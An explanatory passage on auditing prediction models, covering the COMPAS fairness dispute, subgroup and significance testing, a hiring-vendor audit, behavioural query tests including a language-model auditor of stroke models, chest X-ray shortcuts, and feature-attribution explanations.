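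Northpointe replied that the flags were about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, found that the scores were calibrated by race, and Chouldechova found largely the same. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk three times as often as white defendants. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was judging the tool from the position of its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to defendants it had wrongly marked as future criminals.

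*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in assembling ProPublica's records inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains and the dispute is not settled. However, the share of flags that were correct falls from 61% to about 52% when calculated from the corrected reoffending rate and ProPublica's overall error rates.

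The COMPAS scores were not calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who interpreted the rating the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The argument moved from fairness to accuracy in 2018, when Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority was right 67% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, and the difference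 was not statistically significant. A formula using only age and number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS with its 137 variables.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the experiment had given the participants an advantage over judges. The descriptions contained little except facts that predict reoffending, and after every guess the participants learned whether they had been right. Judges have to pick the relevant facts out of a long file and rarely hear whether the defendant reoffended.

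Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested this objection in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Under the original conditions they got nearly the original result, with participants right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked about violent crime, for which the police had rearrested only 11% of defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Rankings give a better comparison. In another test, participants read fuller descriptions of defendants from a state that used a different tool, LSI-R, and received no feedback. The half of the defendants they considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half according to LSI-R included 74%, and the riskiest half according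 to the researchers' own statistical model included 80%.

*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) treated the share of participants who predicted reoffending as a probability. Even in the original data, it found this probability overconfident and less well calibrated than the output of simple statistical models, a weakness that accuracy does not measure. Together, these experiments are a stronger argument against COMPAS's complexity than against statistical prediction.

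The participants in Dressel and Farid's main experiment did not know the defendants' race, but their errors also differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, participants wrongly predicted a new crime for 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants. COMPAS made this error for 40% and 25%, respectively.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica and Northpointe were asking for things that usually cannot both be had. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flags that are right, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the model misses. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the model correctly flags pN(1−FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

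FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The model correctly flags 300 of them and, since 60% of its flags are right, wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The model correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, or 17%. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

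The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of the flags correct, but only if the model missed 74% of that group's reoffenders. A more accurate algorithm would narrow the gap, but would close it only if every flag were correct. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar conflict for calibrated scores, using average scores instead of a threshold.

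The identity does not determine the size of the gap, however. If COMPAS's overall PPV of 61% and overall FNR of 37% had applied to both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Different reoffending rates therefore account for much of the gap ProPublica found, but not all of it.

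In medicine, Wong and colleagues found the same dependence on outcome rates when they tested Epic's revised sepsis model. Its performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group, and they saw no other major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

### What statistics cannot settle

Someone has to decide which inequality matters more, and the answer depends on what happens to the people a model flags. Chouldechova considers a policy in which flagged defendants get a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short penalties. A COMPAS flag that meant 60 more days in jail would have kept Black defendants who did not reoffend there about 13 days longer, on average, than white defendants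 who did not reoffend, even if flags were equally reliable for both groups.

An auditor has more reason to compare false negative rates when a flag brings help. US federal courts, for example, use a score called PCRA to direct support to people under supervision. A wrong flag wastes some of a probation officer's time, but a missed person goes without support, like the Black patients whom the cost-predicting algorithm failed to flag.

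People also disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of error. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as flagging someone wrongly. Anyone who accepts the higher figure will want a lower threshold, which will wrongly flag more people in every group.

The outcome rate itself is open to dispute, because arrests depend on policing as well as on behaviour. Dressel and Farid, quoted by Holsinger and colleagues, note that police arrest Black people for drug offences at almost four times the rate of white people.

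Fair lending law limits how lenders can correct errors that differ between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reports an audit of a fintech lender whose risk model did not use race or gender. The model was miscalibrated across groups, so equally creditworthy people could face different prices. A second model, built by the researchers, included both characteristics and matched the observed default rates in every group, but the law forbids using such a model. It also would not have helped every disadvantaged group. Approvals would have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 0.5 points for men, and they would have fallen by 3 points for Black borrowers and risen by 1 point for other racial and ethnic groups.

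### Groups within groups

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while failing one combination of race and sex. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the population divides evenly by race and sex, and a model selects only Black men and white women, including all of them. The model therefore selects half of each sex and half of each race. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find perfect demographic parity, even though the model selects no Black women.

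A US court faced this problem before anyone raised it about algorithms. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system that harmed Black women in particular. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) reports that the court would not let them sue as Black women, only as women or as Black people, and that the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

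Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. An auditor also has to limit what counts as a group, since any imperfect model is unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of simple rules for defining groups, such as "female and over 60", and check whether any group defined by those rules is both large enough and treated differently enough to matter.

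They proved that this search is equivalent to a general problem in machine learning called weak agnostic learning. The task is to find a rule, from a given class, that predicts labels at least slightly better than guessing, even if no rule in the class predicts them well. Suppose an auditor takes everyone who did not have the outcome and tries to predict from their age, sex and race whom the model flagged. If the model has the same false positive rate in every group, these attributes will not help. A rule that does better than chance identifies a group whose false positive rate is higher or lower than average. The auditor can do this without knowing the model's other inputs.

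Agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple rules like "A and B and C", so no efficient method is guaranteed to find the mistreated group every time. Real data may not resemble the worst case, though, and programmers routinely use methods such as logistic regression to learn rules that are hard to learn in theory. The equivalence applies to each dataset separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on an auditor's data can also find the mistreated group there. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression in this way on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained models with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of groups.

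When such a heuristic finds a group, the evidence is strong because anyone can calculate the group's error rate and check it on new data. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, since the heuristic may have missed a group. Hsu and colleagues studied when finding nothing would prove that no such group exists. They defined a group as everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cut-off, and assumed that the attributes follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They showed that if every cut-off must run through the centre of the population, an efficient algorithm can come as close as the auditor likes to finding the worst-treated group. If other cut-offs are allowed, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful result, provided that a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

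The guarantee is narrow. It doesn't cover small minorities, because a cut-off through the centre always puts half the population in the group. Attributes such as race and sex also don't follow a bell curve. But auditors can test whether their data have the properties the algorithm relies on, as Hsu and colleagues note. If the data pass and the audit finds no mistreated group of this kind, auditors can certify that none exists above the chosen size of disparity.

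### False alarms

Some gaps between groups arise by chance. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) proposes counting a gap as a violation only if it is statistically significant, which conventionally means that a fair model would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold works for a single comparison, but across thousands it would flag many gaps that arose by chance.

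Suppose an auditor has 20 yes/no attributes and examines every group defined by three of them. There are 1,140 ways to choose three attributes and eight combinations of answers for each, which makes 9,120 groups. Testing each group at the 5% level will produce an average of about 456 false alarms, even if the model treats everyone equally, so an auditor who reports only the most extreme results can make any model look discriminatory.

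The crudest way to make false alarms rare is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, but this hides real problems in small groups. If a model's false positive rate is 14%, a single test on 100 people who did not have the outcome will detect a gap of about 7 percentage points. After correction for 9,120 tests, the gap has to be about 16 points. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits false alarms to about 5% of the groups reported. An auditor can also search half of the data for the worst-treated group and then test only that group on the other half.

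*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* includes a group audit of a model that predicts death within 30 days, using 9,806 intensive care patients. The AUC was 0.90 overall, 0.95 for patients under 50, and 0.85 for those aged 80 or older, who died most often. Among 895 Black patients, predicted and observed death rates differed by 2.4 percentage points, above the researchers' limit of 2 points. The researchers flagged five groups in all. They described the results as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

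The age difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the calibration gap is less certain. If about one in ten of the Black patients died, a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of 2 points or more in roughly one in twenty samples of this size. The finding justifies a check on more patients, which takes little effort compared with the harm of systematically misjudging the risk.

### A hiring vendor's four million applications

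Combining data can hide disparities, just as splitting it can create false ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics of 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics screens applicants for employers using online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish people who already do the job well from random players in its database, and the model then recommends or rejects each applicant.

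US regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for adverse impact. They compare each group's selection rate with the most selected group's, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, so no group falls below the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result earlier.

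However, US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. Of the 772 positions in the comparison involving Black applicants, 17.6% showed adverse impact against them, and 10.6% still did after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A quarter of all applications from Black people went to those positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact after correction, and those positions received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have led to a recommendation.

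The overall figures conceal disparities within positions because a group that does badly in some positions can do well in others. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could produce equal selection rates overall. They warn that official guidance on New York City's yearly bias audits appears to tell auditors to combine a vendor's data across positions and employers. A vendor with such disparities could pass an audit that followed this guidance.

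The results do not show that pymetrics or its clients broke the law, since an employer may be able to justify a disparity by the needs of the job. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work, so they could compare selection rates but not false positive or false negative rates. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this made them underestimate the number of affected positions, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test.

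Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that comparisons between groups would miss. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which did not all use the same vendor. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics score a sample of its applicants on hundreds of its models. At least 52 of the models would have recommended each applicant, but people would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

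## Testing a model with chosen inputs

Outcome checks and group audits depend on records of people the model has already scored. An auditor with query access, who can submit inputs and see only the predictions, can also use made-up records. The auditor submits a record, changes something in it, submits it again and compares the two predictions, without having to wait for an outcome. Rare cases are also as easy to test as common ones, because a short program can generate thousands of records for a small group in seconds, whereas a hospital might need years to see that many real patients.

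### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest behavioural test, the auditor changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone. To test a lending model for sex discrimination, the auditor submits the same application once as a man's and once as a woman's. The model fails if the two scores differ by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand. The same method can catch clerical errors when the intended formula is public. Anyone able to query OxRec's Dutch software could have found the wrong weight for drug misuse by switching that entry from no to yes and comparing the change in the score with the published formula.

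In a direction test, the auditor changes an input and checks that the prediction moves in the direction that established knowledge implies. Drowsy stroke patients die more often than alert ones, so the predicted risk of death should rise when the auditor changes "alert" to "drowsy". The model fails if the risk falls. In a step test, the auditor raises a continuous input, such as age, by small amounts. The predicted risk should change gradually, and the model fails if the risk jumps at a value with no medical significance.

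In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Three of those flaws show how the tests work. In an invented example, a woman had a stroke 24 hours ago, is alert and has her full field of vision. A model predicts a 20% risk that she will die within six months, or −1.39 in log-odds.

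| Change to the record | Expected risk | Risk with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to drowsy | 35% | 10% |
| 24 hours since the stroke to 25 hours | about 20% | 40% |
| Full vision to loss of half the visual field | 30% | 14% |

The flaw in the first row reverses the effect of drowsiness. In the original model, drowsiness added an average of about 0.77 to a patient's log-odds, which would bring this woman's to −0.62, a risk of 35%. The flawed copy subtracts 0.77 instead. The flaw in the second row adds 1 to the log-odds of everyone whose stroke was more than 24 hours ago, so her predicted risk doubles within an hour.

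The flaw in the last row subtracts 1 from the predicted log-odds for women who have lost half their visual field, but doesn't change the predictions for men. Suppose this loss should raise predicted risk from 20% to 30% for both a man and a similar woman. With the flaw, the woman's predicted risk falls to 14% instead. An auditor who tested this change only in men's records would miss the flaw.

Auditors therefore repeat each change on many records. They often set the input to one value for everybody, then to the next, and plot the average prediction at each value. The resulting curve is called the partial dependence. Averaging removes noise but can hide a flaw. In the example, loss of vision raises the log-odds by 0.54 in men and lowers them by 0.46 in women, so if half the patients are women, it appears to have almost no effect on average.

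The auditor also has to decide how large a step counts as a failure, because the output of some models, including gradient-boosted trees, changes only in steps. Liu and Yang set the limit at 0.25 in log-odds, which would raise the woman's predicted risk from 20% to 24%.

### Removing an attribute and its proxies

A model that never receives an applicant's race will pass every test that changes race alone. It can still treat people differently by race if it uses a proxy, an input that carries much of the same information. In redlining, for example, lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes, which largely reveal race in a segregated city.

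Deleting the postcode as well would remove information that may be legitimately relevant to the loan, and other proxies might remain. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) instead alter all the other inputs just enough that the attribute can no longer be predicted from them.

Suppose the attribute is membership of one of two groups, and one of the inputs is income. In the first group, the people a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the income ranking earn $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. In the second group, they earn $30,000, $40,000 and $60,000. The auditor replaces both groups' incomes at each rank with the midpoint between them, which gives $25,000, $35,000 and $50,000. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, but an income of $35,000 no longer helps predict which group a person belongs to.

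The auditor treats the other inputs in the same way, then runs the unchanged model on the altered records. If the model does not use the attribute or its proxies, its accuracy should stay the same. Any fall in accuracy measures the attribute's combined direct and indirect influence.

Adler and colleagues first tried this on invented data for which they knew the answer. Each of 6,000 records contained a number (A), its double (B) and its negative (C), and a decision tree learned to sort the records using A alone. The usual way to measure influence is to scramble an input at random. Scrambling A cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing, but scrambling B or C had no effect. With the new method, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53% whichever input they removed, because removing B or C also altered A.

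The researchers audited a decision tree that used US census data on 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The data list education twice, in words and as a number. Scrambling gave the two versions different importance, whereas the new method gave them the same importance. The tree's predictions matched its original ones for 65% of people after the researchers removed education and for 92% after they removed race, so race and its proxies had much less influence than education.

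The method alters one input at a time, so a combination of inputs may still reveal the attribute. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that it removes the attribute completely. The method also works badly on inaccurate models, which have little accuracy to lose. The results for 1,000 German loan applicants were erratic until the researchers compared the predictions from the altered data with the model's original predictions instead of the true outcomes. Even a clear result does not prove discrimination, since a lender may have a legitimate reason to use information associated with race.

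### A blinded audit of 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang tested whether a large language model could audit a prediction model using only queries. They planted the faults themselves, so they could tell how many the audit missed. An auditor of a commercial model cannot tell this, because nobody knows how many faults the model contains.

Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They used 25 facts recorded when patients entered the trial to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and some pairs of inputs. They trained the models on the 11,749 patients who entered before April 1995 and tested them on the 7,686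 who entered later. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79.

The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model by altering the log-odds it returned. The first underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their visual field. The second reversed the effect of an established risk factor. In the third, the predicted risk changed abruptly at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. With the eight originals, this made 32 models.

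The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could write and run code that sent invented patients to a model and returned the predictions, but it could not see the model. The researchers asked it to explain what the model computed and to list any problems and any relationships that would be unexpected given medical knowledge. They did not mention planted flaws. The auditor examined each model three times, in separate sessions that took a median of 16 minutes. A program judged the answers by rules that the researchers had fixed before the first session. A review of every query found no attempt to look inside a model in these sessions.

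GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, which changed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). In the original model, this disorder raised the log-odds of death by only 0.29.

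Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program that searched for the flaws with queries and found all 24. The comparison favours the program, because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of ten established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and search strategy. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions did describe the same three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show what it would find without that hint. When an auditor knows what could go wrong, a simple script seems to be at least as good.

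The language model's main weakness was that it reported too many problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of them against the models, and 655 (60%) failed the preset check. They had expected no more than 10% to fail, and afterwards looked at why so many did.

| What the check of reported problems found | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Real, but smaller than the limit of 0.25 | 412 |
| True only for some patients | 79 |
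| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failures were therefore real effects that were too small or too local to pass. The researchers could not find what 15% of the checkable reports described. They created these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure.

When a model had a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra nearly always listed it first. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of unaltered models. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of those audits, and in 11 it was not in the model at all. Someone reading a single report would have had trouble telling a flawed model from a sound one. Liu and Yang suggest having a program test every reported problem on the model before a person reads the list, which requires only more queries, not outcome data.

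GPT-6 Astra described the models accurately. For each model, it wrote a surrogate, a simpler formula that imitates the model's predictions. On average, the surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for the standard formulas an analyst fitted. But the surrogates had a median of 128 terms, versus 42 for the analyst's formulas, and few clinicians could follow either.

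The researchers also tested whether reading a model can lead to medical discoveries. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 distinct relationships in the unaltered models that were not established risk factors. The researchers counted a relationship as holding if it appeared in the later patients in the stated direction, was statistically significant and remained so after adjusting for the other inputs. Of the 601 relationships, 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A routine statistical search of the training data produced a shorter list of stronger candidates, of which 28% held.

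Discarding relationships that were not significant in the training data raised the language model's rate to 33% and the statistical search's to 30%. The statistical search also found 16 of the 19 distinct relationships from GPT-6 Astra that passed both checks. A flexible model learns a good deal of noise from its training data, so an accurate description of the model will include that noise.

The planted flaws were large. Most changed the log-odds by 1, which turns a risk of 20% into either 40% or 8%, and real flaws may be subtler. The study also used only one language model and one dataset. The dataset is public and much analysed, so GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included some of the trial's results. That could have helped it propose relationships, but would have helped little in finding flaws planted at random.

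### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

An X-ray has no field for age or drowsiness that an auditor can change, but the auditor can still run an invariance test by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the prediction stays the same. If the prediction changes, the model may be using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Researchers have found shortcuts in chest X-ray models by altering images and by testing the models at other hospitals.

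Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The likely reason was that 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. A model that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone would have reached an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from the two hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most parts of the image could be used to identify the hospital.

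To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but chance is very unlikely to have produced a gap that wide.

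The data used to train the first COVID-19 detection models made shortcuts even more effective. Developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any feature that distinguished the sources also distinguished positive from negative images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on images collected this way. The AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals in Spain.

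DeGrave and colleagues then altered images to find out what the model was using. In one test, they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image, and the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37. Any crude edit might disturb the model, so they also swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the log-odds much less. The image with the swapped marker still had a predicted risk of about 99%, so the marker was one clue among several. Patients' position was another, since moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the predicted risk.

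A model can rely on shortcuts and still perform well at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both collections of images. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at every hospital, a model that recognises men will perform well at all of them without detecting the disease.

Another test hides the part of the input that a model should rely on. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out the lungs in chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. For all five conditions tested, models trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, the reverse of what should happen. This does not prove that every model used a shortcut, because some of the conditions, such as an enlarged heart, can show outside the lungs, and blacked-out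 images are unlike anything in the training data. But when the researchers also trained models on images with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74, while a simple model using the patient's birth year, sex and the type of view reached 0.60. In the same test on photographs of the eye, models performed close to chance once the relevant part was hidden, as expected.

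Shortcuts can also come from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A model that relies on drains will identify the patients doctors have already treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In the paper's own test of MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and medical reports, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812. The gap is smaller, but the drain labels are unreliable. The researchers examined five images closely and found drains in three that the data listed as having none.

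Auditors can now use image generators instead of editing images by hand. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays. A sound model should raise its score for the added disease and keep its other scores roughly the same, except where the added disease makes another more likely. All four models they tested raised their scores for diseases the researchers had not asked the generator to add. In one of them, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

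The edited images were partly responsible for these results. Two radiologists who checked 800 of them judged 93% realistic, but for most other diseases, 35% to 50% of the images meant to show the disease also showed an enlarged heart. For fluid in the lungs, the figure was 92%. A model that reported an enlarged heart in these images could have been right. Newer image editors still make mistakes. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) reports that 2,244 of 2,400 requested edits (93.5%) were valid, so an auditor using that editor should expect about one test image in 15 to be wrong.

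In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether altered images can predict how a model will perform on images from a different scanner. They trained pneumonia models on X-rays from one manufacturer's machines and measured how performance changed on another's. Then they tried to predict that change by altering images from the original machines. Simple edits, such as changes to brightness or sharpness, predicted the change poorly, and the best had a correlation of 0.30 with the real changes. A generator that redrew each image as if the other scanner had taken it achieved 0.93.

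The generator did less well on mammograms, where the correlation was 0.69 and it underestimated some of the losses. It had also learned from images from both scanners, so a hospital that wanted to use this method before buying a new scanner would need images from that scanner, though not diagnoses for them.

Tests at other hospitals are therefore still necessary, and they have to check thresholds as well as rankings. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. One model still ranked patients well at Stanford, where its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi its average AUC rose, probably because the labels there were more accurate. But when they kept the thresholds they had chosen at the NIH, the same model detected less than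 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, down from 42% at the NIH.

### Impossible patients and untested inputs

An auditor who changes inputs freely will create patients who cannot exist. In the stroke data, "drowsy" and "unconscious" are separate yes-or-no entries for different levels of consciousness, so a program that switches entries one by one will create patients who are both, as well as patients whose brain scan showed damage even though they never had a scan. No training record contained these combinations, and an alarming prediction for such a patient may never affect anyone. The auditor can restrict the test to combinations that occur in real records, but query access alone does not provide those records.

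Direction tests judge a model against medical or financial knowledge, which may be incomplete. GPT-6 Astra flagged 156 effects as running in the wrong direction. Liu and Yang could not judge 43 of them because the factors involved were not on their list of ten. Some factors have no single correct direction. In the stroke trial, patients with low or high blood pressure fared worse than those in between, so a test that requires risk to rise steadily with blood pressure would fail a correct model. A test can also fail a model for reproducing a real pattern in the records, for example if patients with asthma survive pneumonia more often because doctors treat them more aggressively.

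Behavioural tests also find only the problems that somebody thinks to test for, and some are hard to anticipate. Zech and colleagues discovered that a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. They learned why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark inverted.

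Auditors can rarely test every possible input. The Dutch inspectorate could run every combination of OxRec's inputs, but the stroke models have 21 yes-or-no inputs, which alone give about 2.1 million combinations. With 60 possible ages, 100 blood pressures, 49 values for the hours since the stroke and nine for the number of symptoms that doctors could not assess, the total is over five trillion. Models that take images have more possible inputs than any computer could run.

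A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong about everybody. Suppose a programming error halved every stroke patient's predicted odds of dying. A patient whose true risk was 20% would get a prediction of 11%. Drowsiness would still raise the predicted risk, the predictions would still have no abrupt steps, and irrelevant changes would still make no difference. An auditor would notice the error only by comparing the predictions with what happened to the patients.

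## What explanation methods add to an audit

Behavioural tests show how a model's predictions respond to chosen inputs. Many auditors also want an account of why the model made a particular prediction. A separate method can produce this account, called a post hoc explanation, after the model is trained. Some methods query the model many times and condense the results, while others also need access to the model's internals. Either way, the explanation leaves out most of what the model computes. To test whether explanations keep what an auditor needs, researchers have built models with known defects and checked whether the explanations reveal them.

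### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. Software called SHAP calculates them for predictive models.

Suppose a lender's model uses only two facts about each applicant, and predicts these risks of default:

| | Low debt | High debt |
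|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 5% | 15% |
| Missed payment | 10% | 40% |

If a quarter of applicants fall into each cell, the average prediction is 17.5%. An applicant with high debt and a missed payment has a predicted risk of 40%, which is 22.5 points above the average. The Shapley values divide those points between the high debt and the missed payment.

Someone who learns only that the applicant missed a payment would expect a prediction of 25%, the average of 10% and 40%. The missed payment therefore adds 7.5 points, and learning about the debt then adds 15. In the opposite order, the debt adds 10 points and the missed payment adds 12.5. An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all orders, so the missed payment gets 10 points and the debt gets 12.5. With ten inputs there are about 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

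The shares add up correctly, but they do not predict what would happen if the applicant's record changed. Without the missed payment, this applicant's risk would fall from 40% to 15%, a drop of 25 points rather than 10.

### Four other kinds of explanation

A saliency map colours each part of an image according to how much it affects the prediction. The simplest method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such a map shows where a network finds information but not how the network uses it. In one example, two maps of the same photograph, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute, looked essentially the same.

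In the lending example, a partial dependence plot averages over applicants, so it shows a missed payment adding 15 points, although the increase is 5 for applicants with low debt and 25 for those with high debt. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would show the difference.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. If the lender rejects everyone with a risk above 20%, the applicant could get the loan with no missed payment, which lowers the risk to 15%, or with low debt, which lowers it to 10%. Both explanations are true, so the lender can choose which one to give.

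A surrogate only approximates the original model. Suppose an analyst approximates the lender's model with a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each fact. The best fit starts at zero and adds 15 points for a missed payment and 20 for high debt. This formula accounts for 86% of the variation in the model's predictions, but it differs from the model by 5 points for every applicant and predicts zero risk for the safest ones.

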